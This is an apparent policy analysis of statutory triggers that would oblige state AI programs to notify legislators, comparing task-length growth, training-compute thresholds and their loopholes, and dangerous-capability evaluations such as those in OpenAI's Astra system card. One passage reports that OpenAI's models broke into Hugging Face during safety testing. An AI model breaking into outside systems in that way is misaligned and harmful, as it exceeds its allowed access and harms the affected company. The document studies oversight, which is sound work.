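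The 120-day assumption is close to the latest measured doubling time for AI task length. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024, and 135 days in 2025. According to Newsroom America, METR's earlier plot showed a doubling every four months by the time of METR's November 2026 update. The doubling time is also much more robust than the time horizons themselves, and changed by less than 10% in all of ErnestScribbler's reanalyses.

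| Doubling time | Growth over 14 days | Growth over 90 days | Growth over one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 210 days | 1.05 | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| 135 days | 1.07 | 1.6 | 6.5 |
| 120 days | 1.08 | 1.7 | 8.2 |
| 60 days | 1.18 | 2.8 | 68 |

The last row is hypothetical, but there is some reason to include it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. That estimate uses a different index and concerns one company. But if a state program sped up similarly, a yearly report would become outdated much faster, while a two-week limit would still keep the growth small.

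The statutory deadline may be the smaller part of the delay. Suppose the defense laboratory tests its models every 90 days, and a model crosses the threshold the day after a test, so that the next test starts about 90 days later. METR's evaluations typically take at least one to two weeks, because testers have to restart failed runs and check for cheating. If this one takes two weeks, and the contractor and the Pentagon then use the full 14 days that S. 4656 allows them, the committees learn of the crossing about 118 days after it happens. At a doubling time of 120 days, the measure has almost doubled by then, even though everyone met their deadlines. Monthly testing would cut about two months from the worst case, which is more than Congress could cut by requiring immediate notice.

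A drafter can also allow for the delay by lowering the threshold. If legislators want to be notified by the time a model reaches a 32-hour time horizon, and the worst-case lag is one doubling time, the threshold should be no higher than 16 hours. It should be lower still because a program's capability rises in jumps as new models arrive. Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12 hours. That is a 2.4-fold increase, whereas steady doubling every 120 days would have produced an increase of about 1.5-fold.

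These factors describe growth in the measure, and the same factor can represent different gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A threshold should therefore specify a level that legislators have reason to care about, not just a percentage increase since the last report.

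A compute trigger can avoid detection lag by requiring notice before a program crosses the compute threshold. If a program had to give notice 30 days before a 90-day training run, the committees would learn of the run about four months before the model was finished. They would also hear about runs the program later canceled and models that turned out to be disappointing. A trigger based on an evaluation of a finished model fires only after the capability exists, but the notice can describe what the model did.

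### What nuclear safeguards have that AI lacks

Nuclear inspectors already work with both a quantity and a time limit. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as a "significant quantity", roughly the amount at which it can't rule out that someone could make a bomb. It aims to detect a diversion within one month for separated plutonium and within three months for plutonium in spent reactor fuel, which takes longer to turn into a weapon.

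These figures depend on several facts about the material. Inspectors can weigh plutonium, and what enters a facility should equal what leaves it plus what remains. The agency can also put different materials on a common scale. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, it multiplies the weight in kilograms by the square of the enrichment, so 100 kilograms enriched to 20% counts as 4 "effective kilograms". Effective compute attempts something similar for AI, but there is no agreed formula for converting better algorithms into extra computation. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI capability has no scale like Celsius, on which each extra unit always means the same increase.

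The IAEA also has a detailed account of the technical steps from raw material to a weapon. Engineers can estimate how long each step takes, and the detection goals roughly follow from those estimates. Nobody has a comparable estimate of how long it takes to get from a dangerous AI capability to serious harm. That time might depend on a single decision to connect the model to a military network. A model is also easy to copy, and copying leaves the original unchanged, so an inspector can't detect it by checking the inventory.

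Even nuclear accounting is inexact, because some material stays in pipes and equipment, and operators estimate it with models that are less certain than ordinary measurements. The IAEA treats this uncertainty as part of the accounts, and an AI statute could likewise require each notice to include the uncertainty interval as well as the best estimate. Legislators can also work backwards from the time they need, as the IAEA does. If Congress needs 60 days to hold a classified briefing and amend a funding bill, it can subtract those days from the warning it expects to have. The result will be much rougher than the IAEA's, but it is a better basis for a deadline than the date of the annual report.

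### Misses and false alarms

A miss is a real crossing that does not trigger a notice. With any imperfect measure, lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms. A rule based on the top of the interval would have required a notice for Opus 4.6 at the hypothetical 16-hour threshold, while a rule based on the best estimate would not.

The right balance depends on how much harm each error does. Let M be the harm from a miss, F the harm from a false alarm, and p the probability that the program has crossed the threshold. Notice is worthwhile when the expected harm from silence, pM, is greater than the expected harm from giving notice, (1 − p)F, which is true when p is greater than F/(F + M). If a miss does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, officials should give notice once the probability is above 1 in 21, or about 5%.

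A duty to stop needs stronger evidence than a duty to report. If a mistaken stop does half as much harm as a miss, the probability has to be above one third. The exact harms are guesses, but they give a rough idea of how far below a pausing threshold the reporting threshold can be. Koessler and colleagues describe a similar two-level system used by Britain's nuclear regulator. A yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between these levels, operators can continue but must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Koessler and colleagues suggest that, for AI, one condition for continuing in the middle range could be that the developer has notified certain people inside or outside the company.

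A threshold can be set too low, because committees have few staff who can read classified technical reports. Suppose a low threshold catches 19 of every 20 crossings but produces so many notices that staff read only half of them carefully. They would then understand nine or ten of the 20 crossings. If a stricter threshold caught only 16 but staff read nine out of ten notices carefully, they would understand about 14. A drafter should therefore count an unread notice as a miss. These reading rates are invented, because no legislature has yet received notices of this kind.

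Most of the excess notices would probably be repeats, because a program that had crossed a threshold would keep reporting every later model above it. The statute could require another notice only when the measure has doubled since the last notice. If a measure doubles every 120 days, that means about three notices a year for each measure, which a small staff could read. A short standard form with the old score, the new score and the interval between them on the first page would also help.

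## Training compute as a trigger

Lawmakers have used training compute more than any other measure of AI models. The European Union, California and a former US executive order have set thresholds in FLOP. The FRONTIER Act bill and Representative Foushee's amendment would also do so, with the amendment using a far lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP. A program can calculate its training compute with a short formula before training begins, and nobody has to predict what the finished model will be able to do.

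### Two ways of counting

One method estimates training compute from the size of the model and the amount of training text, using a rule of thumb of six operations per parameter for each token, or piece of text. About two of the six are used to make a prediction, and about four to work out how to correct it. Training a model with a trillion parameters (10^12) on 16.7 trillion tokens (1.67 × 10^13) takes 6 × 10^12 × 1.67 × 10^13, or almost exactly 10^26 FLOP.

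The other method calculates training compute from the hardware. It multiplies the number of chips, each chip's peak operations per second, the share of that peak the chips actually reach (their utilization), and the length of the run in seconds. A cluster of 50,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 FLOP per second and running at 40% utilization, performs 2 × 10^19 FLOP per second. It reaches 10^26 FLOP in five million seconds, or about 58 days.

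The short formula can be badly wrong for models that use only some of their parameters at a time. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token. With its 14.8 trillion training tokens, using 37 billion parameters gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which matches the developer's figure in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026). Using all 671 billion gives a total 18 times as high. In the hardware method, the uncertain number is utilization. If the 50,000 chips ran at 30% instead of 40%, the same 58 days would produce only 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP, so an official who can choose the utilization figure can determine whether the run crosses the threshold.

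The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give both formulas and let a company use any method it judges accurate to within 30%. A notice statute could reasonably require both calculations. One uses the model's design and dataset and the other uses the data center's logs, so a large gap between the results would give an auditor a reason to ask questions. The statute should also apply its threshold to the top of the error margin, since training reported at 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP with a 30% margin could actually have used 10^26.

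### What existing clauses count

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to report ongoing or planned development of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, noted that no known model had crossed the general threshold by the end of 2024. They also found it unclear whether fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, more specialized dataset) counted toward the total.

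The EU's AI Act is more specific. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and the company must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold or learning that it will. Companies allocate chips long before a big run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before they start. If the estimate is too low to require notice, they must keep checking it throughout the model's life. Under the same rule, a program that made its estimate on the first day of the 58-day run above would have to give notice by day 14, more than six weeks before the run ended.

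The Commission interprets "cumulative" to include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a company generates 100 private training samples and keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. Compute for safety tests doesn't count, and neither does compute that improves the model only through "lessons learnt by humans", such as exploratory research that leads to a better training method. That last exclusion would need rewriting for a program like the defense laboratory's, where the model picks the experiments and learns from them itself. Under a literal reading, the compute for those experiments might count, though the Commission probably didn't have this case in mind.

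A company whose model is over the threshold can argue that the model poses no systemic risk, but it has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. State programs would do well to have a similar rule, so that a program that disputes the significance of a crossing still has to send the notice first. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules only since August 2, 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), so there is little experience of how companies count training compute when they could be fined. The Act's text, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline*, also excludes research and development before a model reaches the market or enters service. A statute for state programs would have to drop that exclusion, since much of what legislators would want to know about happens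 at that stage.

The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, counts compute from the original training run plus "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other substantial modification". This fixes the main gap in the executive order but creates a smaller one. The bill defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a company deploys a model, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office says the total covers later modifications if they are substantial. An agency could argue that extra training on a model it never deployed was not a substantial modification and didn't count. A drafter can avoid this argument by counting all later training.

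| Text | Threshold in operations | What counts | When the duty or status begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10^26, or 10^23 for mainly biological data | Unclear for fine-tuning | While development is planned or under way |
| EU AI Act, as the Commission reads it | 10^25 | All compute that adds to capability, with listed exclusions | Within two weeks of meeting the threshold or knowing it will be met |
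| FRONTIER Act bill | 10^26 | Original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, other substantial modification | When the developer starts training |

### The case for compute

Heim and Koessler make the fullest case for this measure in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argue that training compute is easy to calculate, that developers know it early, that outsiders can check it, and that it correlates with capability. They add that a developer who uses less compute to stay below a threshold will get a weaker model if its algorithms are the same.

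They accept that training compute correlates only loosely with risk. More compute tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, fewer errors tend to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more risk, but each link is imperfect. Like Koessler and colleagues, they would therefore use compute only as an initial filter. They wrote about private companies, but a duty to notify a legislature is the kind of light requirement they would attach to such a filter.

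Calculating the total has become harder since they recommended counting only pretraining, the first and largest training run. Their reason was that fine-tuning usually added about 1% and, with one small exception, never more than about 14%. Developers now also rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. Suppose a program pretrains a trillion-parameter model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP. The model then generates 10^13 tokens of attempted solutions, and the program trains it on a tenth of those tokens. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the attempts take 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and training on the selected tenth takes another 6 × 10^24. The total is about 1.16 × 10^26, but a clause limited to pretraining would count only 9 × 10^25. The EU and FRONTIER wordings seem better on this point.

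The claim that developers know a run's training compute early has held up well. Heim and Koessler estimate, on optimistic assumptions, that renting chips for a 10^26 FLOP run would cost about $70 million, so developers plan such runs in advance. Reinforcement learning is easier to extend than pretraining, so the EU has good reason to require companies to keep checking the total.

Outsiders' ability to check compute depends on what they can see. A cloud provider can measure how much computing a customer uses without seeing the model or its data. Without such access, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, still estimates the computing capacity of five leading developers in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The training compute of a single model is harder to estimate from outside. In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 public models trained with over 10^25 FLOP and couldn't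 rule out another 22. When it inferred compute from benchmark scores, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

### How well compute tracks capability

Recent evidence most weakens the assumption that training compute correlates with capability. Epoch AI puts xAI's Grok 4, the largest training run it knew of in July 2026, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10^25, less than a seventh as much. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would therefore have covered Grok 4 but not GPT-5, even though GPT-5 scores 150.0 on Epoch AI's index of general capability and Grok 4 scores 147.4. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* also reports that assessors didn't find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models.

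These are outside estimates, and GPT-5's training compute may have been just above the threshold. But even if both figures were off by a factor of two in opposite directions, Grok 4 would still have used nearly twice as much compute as GPT-5. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked algorithmic improvements that its competitors had.

Better algorithms would weaken any fixed threshold, even if every developer used the same algorithms. If they cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites the researcher Sara Hooker's view that hard-coded thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks the limited role they give compute. They also treat algorithmic progress as natural change rather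 than evasion. This is a fair answer about evasion, but legislators could still miss a dangerous model that falls below the threshold, whether or not anyone intended that.

A developer can also get more from the same training compute by distillation, which trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The Commission's guidelines don't count the compute that trained the larger model. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest allowing for compute savings of up to about tenfold from distillation. If a state program trained both models, the larger one should already have triggered a notice. This omission is more serious when the larger model belongs to a company, because the program's records may show only a modest training run.

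Inference, the computing a model does when someone uses it, can also substitute for training compute. A model that writes out long chains of reasoning, or tries a problem many times and keeps the best answer, can match a model with much more training. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the example of a capability that would need 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 if it uses more inference. Its survey of existing compute thresholds found none that attaches a duty to inference. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more inference can make up for about 100 times less training, though they warn that their estimates come from experiments designed for other purposes.

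This substitution is probably more attractive to a government than to a company. Using 1,000 times the usual compute on each answer would make a public chatbot impractical, but an agency might be willing to do so for a few hundred questions about weaknesses in an adversary's network. The capacity to run AI agents is also growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that it grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity as a whole grew 2.6-fold.

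*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) argues for including inference in any measure of a model's performance. But a trigger based on total inference compute would mostly measure how much a model is used. If each of the 1.3 million users of the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform went through 100,000 tokens a day on a trillion-parameter model, they would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 13 months without any new capability. Inference compute per task would be more informative but much harder to define.

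The number of models above each threshold is a problem for regulators of private companies. Pistillo and Villalobos counted about 20 models over 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, and Epoch AI counted 33 some months later. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens more to pass 10^25 FLOP within months and reported that the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects that about 30 notable public models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, with low and high scenarios of 61 and 528 for 2030.

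A legislature that is notified only about its own government's programs would receive far fewer notifications than a regulator that also covers private developers. The usual objection to low thresholds, that they burden startups and academics, also applies less to state programs. Notifying the legislature would be a small burden for a defense laboratory that can fund a 10^25 FLOP training run. A drafter could therefore use the EU's figure, or a lower one, even though the EU's figure is becoming too low for the private market.

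### Acquired weights, split runs and secret clusters

A government that adapts someone else's model might never cross a compute threshold. Suppose a company trains a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and an agency obtains the weights and trains them further on secret data with 1% as much compute, or 5 × 10^24 FLOP. If the law counts only the agency's own compute, its total is a twentieth of the FRONTIER threshold and half of the EU threshold, even though it has one of the most heavily trained models in the world.

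The Commission's rule for companies that modify other companies' models would not help much. Such a company normally takes on a provider's duties only if its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, which in this example is about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP. If the company doesn't know the original total and can't estimate it, the threshold for modifying a systemic-risk model drops to a third of 10^25, or 3.3 × 10^24. An agency under the same rule would therefore have to give notice only if it didn't know the original total and couldn't estimate it. The Commission says that few modifications may currently meet the criterion.

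A better rule would count all the compute used to train the model, whoever paid for it. The agency would then cross the threshold on the day it took control of the model, and its contract would have to require the company to disclose the total. For open-weight models, which anyone can download, the agency might have only an outside estimate. These models matter too, because the best of them trail closed models in cyber capability by only six to seven months, according to Epoch AI.

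If inherited compute counts, the legislature learns that the program holds a frontier model, but later changes could still go unreported. Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original compute. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have covered fine-tuning of the largest models if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. The agency's 1% would be under both limits. Yet Heim and Koessler cite estimates that fine-tuning and other improvements after pretraining can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times the training compute would. Any threshold on added compute low enough to reliably catch the important changes would also cover a great many unimportant ones.

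Splitting a training run could also let a state program evade a compute threshold. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that such a threshold works only if the authorities can see the clusters that train advanced models and if models below the threshold are not dangerous. Advances in training across many small sites could make those clusters harder to see. A state program could more easily split a run on paper, by having one contractor do the first half of the training and another the second, or by renaming the model at the start of a budget year. The Commission treats everything a company does to a model after pretraining begins, or has others do on its behalf, as part of the same model's lifecycle. A statute could use the same rule and add up the compute across sites, contractors and years.

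Training compute is hardest for outsiders to measure when the cluster is classified, because researchers can't count chips from satellite images of a site they don't know about, and the agency won't publish its spending. Compute is one of the easier things for an inspector with clearance and access to check, because the cluster's software already logs which chips each job used and for how long. The inspector can read those logs without learning what the model is for.

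The size of a cluster is enough to set an upper limit on the compute a job could have used. The 50,000 chips in the earlier example can perform at most 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP a day, even at an impossible 100% utilization, so no job there can reach 10^26 FLOP in less than 23 days. An inspector could therefore ask only about jobs that ran for at least 23 days or continued the training of an earlier model. If each chip and its share of the cooling drew 1.4 kilowatts, the full 58-day run would also use about 97 gigawatt-hours of electricity, which would be difficult to keep off the program's power bill.

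These meters count operations of every kind. Energy Department supercomputers simulate nuclear weapons and climate as well as training AI, and a cluster that serves a popular chatbot is busy all day. A meter reading should therefore prompt a question about what the computer was running, but should not trigger the notice duty by itself. Executive Order 14110 required separate reports on computing clusters above a certain speed. A similar register of state programs' clusters, open to the committees, would make it harder for a program to leave a whole cluster out of its count.

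### Effective compute as a repair

Analysts calculate effective compute by multiplying raw compute by an efficiency factor. If GPT-5 performed at least as well as Grok 4 with less than a seventh of the compute, its methods were at least seven times as efficient. Its effective compute, with Grok 4 as the baseline, would be at least 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is well above the 10^26 threshold, although its raw compute was below it.

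Effective compute depends on an estimate of algorithmic efficiency, so analysts who agree on the raw count can still disagree about whether notice is due. Suppose a program trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. If one team of analysts estimates that its algorithms are three times as efficient as the reference model's, effective compute is 9 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the 10^26 threshold, and no notice is due. If another team estimates a factor of ten, effective compute is 3 × 10^26 FLOP, three times the threshold, and notice is due.

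Assessors could reasonably disagree about a model's effective compute. Heim and Koessler find no agreement on which performance measure to use, or on whether to apply it before or after the model's later training. Prediction error on text changes smoothly with compute but is a poor guide to danger. Benchmarks are closer to what legislators care about but easier to game. An effective-compute trigger also provides much less early warning than raw compute, because nobody can measure the algorithmic efficiency factor until the model exists. Heim and Koessler think effective compute suits companies' internal use and recommend against it for regulators. The case against it seems even stronger for a secret program, which may especially want to hide its algorithms.

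If analysts have to test a finished model anyway, a statute might as well refer to the test results. Converting those results into FLOP makes them look more exact than they are.

A cruder fix that keeps the count objective would be for the statute to lower its raw threshold on a fixed schedule, for example to a third of the previous figure each year. A threshold of 10^26 would fall to about 1.1 × 10^25 after two years. The schedule would be wrong whenever algorithms improved faster or slower than the drafter guessed, but every official could read the current threshold from the statute. The FRONTIER Act bill, by contrast, lets its Under Secretary raise the figure but not lower it.

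Heim and Koessler also mention a threshold that stays at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. If Grok 4 is the largest, the threshold is 5 × 10^25, which GPT-5 would have just crossed. Epoch AI finds that frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year, so the threshold would rise quickly, and a state program could keep making more capable models without crossing it. The rule is therefore better for tracking the technological race than for alerting a legislature when its own government has a dangerous model.

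### Compute on the three tests

Raw training compute is probably the most objective of the four candidate triggers. Two auditors with the same logs and counting rules should usually get totals within 30% of each other, whereas METR's different ways of scoring GPT-5.6 Sol gave time horizons more than 20 times apart. The counting rules need care, especially for reinforcement learning and inherited weights, but a drafter can settle most of them in advance. Compute's weakness is validity, as the comparison of Grok 4 and GPT-5 shows.

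How well a training-compute trigger resists manipulation depends on how the agency gets its model. An agency that trains a model from scratch can't easily stay below a low threshold without accepting a weaker one. But an agency that holds a commercial model can stay below it without trying, unless the law counts the compute the developer used to train that model. Current American policy tells national security agencies to adapt commercial or open-source models, so a trigger that leaves out this inherited compute would miss much of what they do.

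Compute is also the fastest trigger for a new model. A sensible first filter would be a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, including inherited compute, with notice due before training starts. In the defense laboratory case, the committees would have heard about the model before its training began. If the engineers then handed over their research without training the model further, its training compute would stay the same, so no second notice would follow.

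## Dangerous-capability evaluation results as a trigger

Capability evaluations are a better guide than training compute to whether a model can break into a power company's network or help a novice grow a pathogen, because testers give the model tasks of that kind and record how well it does. Training compute is a poor guide to these abilities. But evaluations produce scores, so a statute that uses them as a trigger has to specify which scores require notification.

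### How testers get from a threat to an answer

Testers choose a threat, build tasks that approximate its hardest part, decide how much help to give the model (elicitation), score its answers, and compare the score with a threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model on September 3, contains detailed examples in biology and cybersecurity.

OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. Testing this directly would be unsafe because it would mean asking novices to make a weapon. OpenAI assumes that novices mostly lack hands-on laboratory skill, especially the kind that people rarely write down, so it tests whether a model can supply that skill.

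For a test called TroubleshootingBench, scientists with PhDs wrote out 52 laboratory procedures that they had used themselves. They changed several steps of any published procedure so that a model couldn't look up the answer. They then wrote three questions for each procedure. Each question describes a realistic mistake and the failed experiment that followed, and the model has to find and fix the mistake. OpenAI gave the 156 questions to 12 independent experts and set its threshold at 36.4%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. Astra scored 48.4%.

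That score may be too low, because OpenAI trains its models to refuse some dangerous questions, and a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have answered correctly. If refusals count as correct answers, Astra scores 63.5%. Astra is above the line either way, but how refusals are counted decides the result of another OpenAI test, which has 60 multiple-choice questions and a line of 80%. Astra answered 38 correctly, or 63%. Counting refusals as correct raises that to 54, or 90%. SecureBio, a nonprofit that also tested Astra, leaves refused questions out of its scores, and the same method would give about 86% here. A state program may have a version of a model that doesn't refuse, and a statute should require the program to test that version.

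Astra scored 100% on the cyber test ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tested. The test uses 41 known flaws in V8, software that runs the code on web pages. For each flaw, the model gets the source code, a short description, the patch that fixed the flaw and standard programming tools, and has five attempts to turn the flaw into a working attack. An automatic grader checks for 16 signs of progress, ending with the ability to run any code the attacker likes. If any attempt succeeds completely, the flaw counts as 100%. Otherwise, the model gets credit for the share of the 16 signs it reached. The final score is the average over all 41 flaws.

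OpenAI has no numerical threshold to compare this with, because it defines the Critical level of cyber capability in words. A model reaches that level if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. A perfect score on ExploitBench doesn't demonstrate either ability, because the testers tell the model where the flaw is.

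OpenAI's own specialists therefore had Astra attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, without giving it any ideas. Astra produced a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The specialists then found that this version of the browser lacked some protections, and Astra needed 12 more hours to break the official version. Astra produced a working attack on the operating system within 12 hours. OpenAI concluded that Astra meets the Critical level.

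### Three ways to word the trigger

A drafter can require notice when a model "demonstrates" a capability, when the developer "cannot rule it out", or when the model's score on a named test passes a set threshold. If OpenAI had been a state program subject to the seven-day limit in S. 4656, its results for Astra would have triggered notice at a different time under each wording.

With the word "demonstrates", the notice would have been due by September 10, a week after OpenAI published its finding. But an official who wanted to wait could have cited results from Irregular, a security company. OpenAI had Irregular test Astra on FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of them, compared with 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but it solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The official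 could also have pointed out that one browser and one operating system are not "many" systems.

A trigger that applies only when a model "demonstrates" a dangerous biological capability might never be met, because every test uses a harmless substitute for the real threat. Astra crossed the threshold on three of the four tests for the High level. OpenAI treats it as High as a precaution and acknowledges that laboratory studies might change that conclusion.

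A "cannot rule it out" trigger would have brought the cyber notice forward by several weeks. In mid-July, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during safety testing. OpenAI tightened its controls and soon afterwards determined that Astra "might reach" the Critical level. That finding is close to "cannot rule it out", so notice would probably have been due in late July or August.

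Under this wording, a cautious program would notify the legislature about every model because careful testing can rule out very little, while a careless program could avoid giving notice by claiming to be sure. The statute should therefore specify what evidence is enough to rule out a capability. For example, it could require that a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests scored well below the threshold on two different tests in the past 90 days.

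If a fixed score triggers notice, the choice of test and threshold determines whether notice is required. Astra solved 38% of the FrontierCyber challenges, so a 30% threshold would have required notice as soon as Irregular reported the result, while a 50% threshold would not have. In biology, Astra passed the threshold on TroubleshootingBench but not on ProtocolQA, which uses errors in published procedures. Its ProtocolQA score was 41%, or 45% with refusals counted as correct, and the threshold was 54%.

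| Wording | Notice about cyber capability | Notice about biological capability |
|---|---|---|
| The model "demonstrates" it | By September 10, if attacks on two systems are enough | None unless further studies confirm it |
| The developer "cannot rule it out" | Late July or August | Within a week of the test results |
| At least 30% on FrontierCyber, or 36.4% on TroubleshootingBench | Within a week of the test result | Within a week of the test result |
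| At least 50% on FrontierCyber, or 54% on ProtocolQA | None | None |

A good clause would probably combine a fixed score threshold with a "cannot rule it out" standard. Officials would have to give notice if the score passed the threshold, whatever they thought of the test, or if other evidence, such as a break-in during testing, made them doubt a lower score. "Demonstrates" is a better standard for a rule that stops a program, where a false alarm does more harm.

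### Executive Order 14409 as a working example

The US government has already built a trigger of this kind for private companies' models. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of cyber capability. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order doesn't define that term, as the Congressional Research Service points out.

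The director of the NSA designates each model after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, the director of CISA and, as appropriate, others from the War Department. Under the order, as published in the Federal Register, the agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company might never learn how its own model scored. Companies that join the voluntary framework can ask whether a model under development would be covered, but they can't opt out of the assessment, as Breaking Defense noted. The framework lets the developer of a designated model give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and the government helps choose those partners.

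The order doesn't require anyone to notify Congress, so a committee that wanted to know which models the NSA had designated would have to ask. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) found no requirement to send Congress an unclassified summary and no role for the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress.

Legislators have had trouble learning even how the system works. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported on August 3 that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified. The framework itself was unclassified, but the White House hadn't published it, though OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. It was still unpublished in October, when *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that two Democratic senators were asking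 officials about industry influence on it.

There are reasonable grounds for keeping the benchmark secret. Hickok accepts that secrecy stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. It also keeps the tasks out of companies' training data, so a model can't score well by remembering the answers. Neither reason applies to the intelligence and armed services committees, which already handle classified material.

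A more serious problem is that one official both sets the standard and applies it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that no outside expert can catch the NSA's errors, and suggests using federally funded research centers as assessors. The objection would be stronger for a state program, because the NSA belongs to the War Department, which would use many of the models. The order also doesn't require the agency to test models the government has trained or adapted itself. The benchmark covers only cyber capability, so a model that could help design a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would never meet it.

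Still, the order shows that an executive can set a capability threshold quickly when it has a deadline. The White House reported that the framework was finished about two months after the order, whereas the definition of a reportable cyber incident was still unsettled after four years. Outsiders cannot judge the threshold's quality, but a legislature could reasonably give an agency months rather than years to set one.

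To turn the order into a capability trigger, Congress could keep the classified benchmark and extend it to models that the government trains, commissions, holds or directs. It could then require the director to tell the committees about each designation within seven days, and about any change to the threshold before the change takes effect.

Some of the standard could also be public. A proposal in the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* would have the Commerce Department publish criteria for restricting companies' models, including which capabilities trigger review and how severe they must be, and have Congress write these criteria into law. A notice statute could likewise publish its capabilities and severity levels and keep only the evaluation tasks secret. Representative Nathaniel Moran's pending AI Incident Reporting Act takes a similar approach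 by using capabilities to define the models it covers, according to thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*.

### Making the program test

A program that never tests its model has no score to trigger notification. The "materially increased capability" clause in S. 4656 has the same weakness because it covers only what someone discovers. The executive order has a similar gap. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* quotes Representative Don Beyer's complaint that companies can still release powerful models without "meaningful evaluation or review". A trigger based on evaluations therefore needs a separate duty to test.

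Companies often do much of their testing shortly before they release a model, but a secret program may never release anything. The duty should therefore start when training ends, and the program should have to finish a first round of tests before its staff use the model for other work. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI began requiring certain tests of a model's behavior before internal use, and it paused work that didn't meet its new safeguards. The incident also shows that testing itself can be dangerous, so the statute should require secure conditions for the tests as well as a deadline.

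After the first round, the program should retest on a fixed schedule and after any important change, such as further training. New tools and extra computing power can matter just as much, even though the model stays the same. In the attacks on the browser and the operating system, Astra could use the web and direct up to 64 copies of itself. Testing one copy working alone would have revealed much less about what 64 could do. Full testing after every small adjustment would be impractical, but a short set of screening tasks could show whether a full round is necessary.

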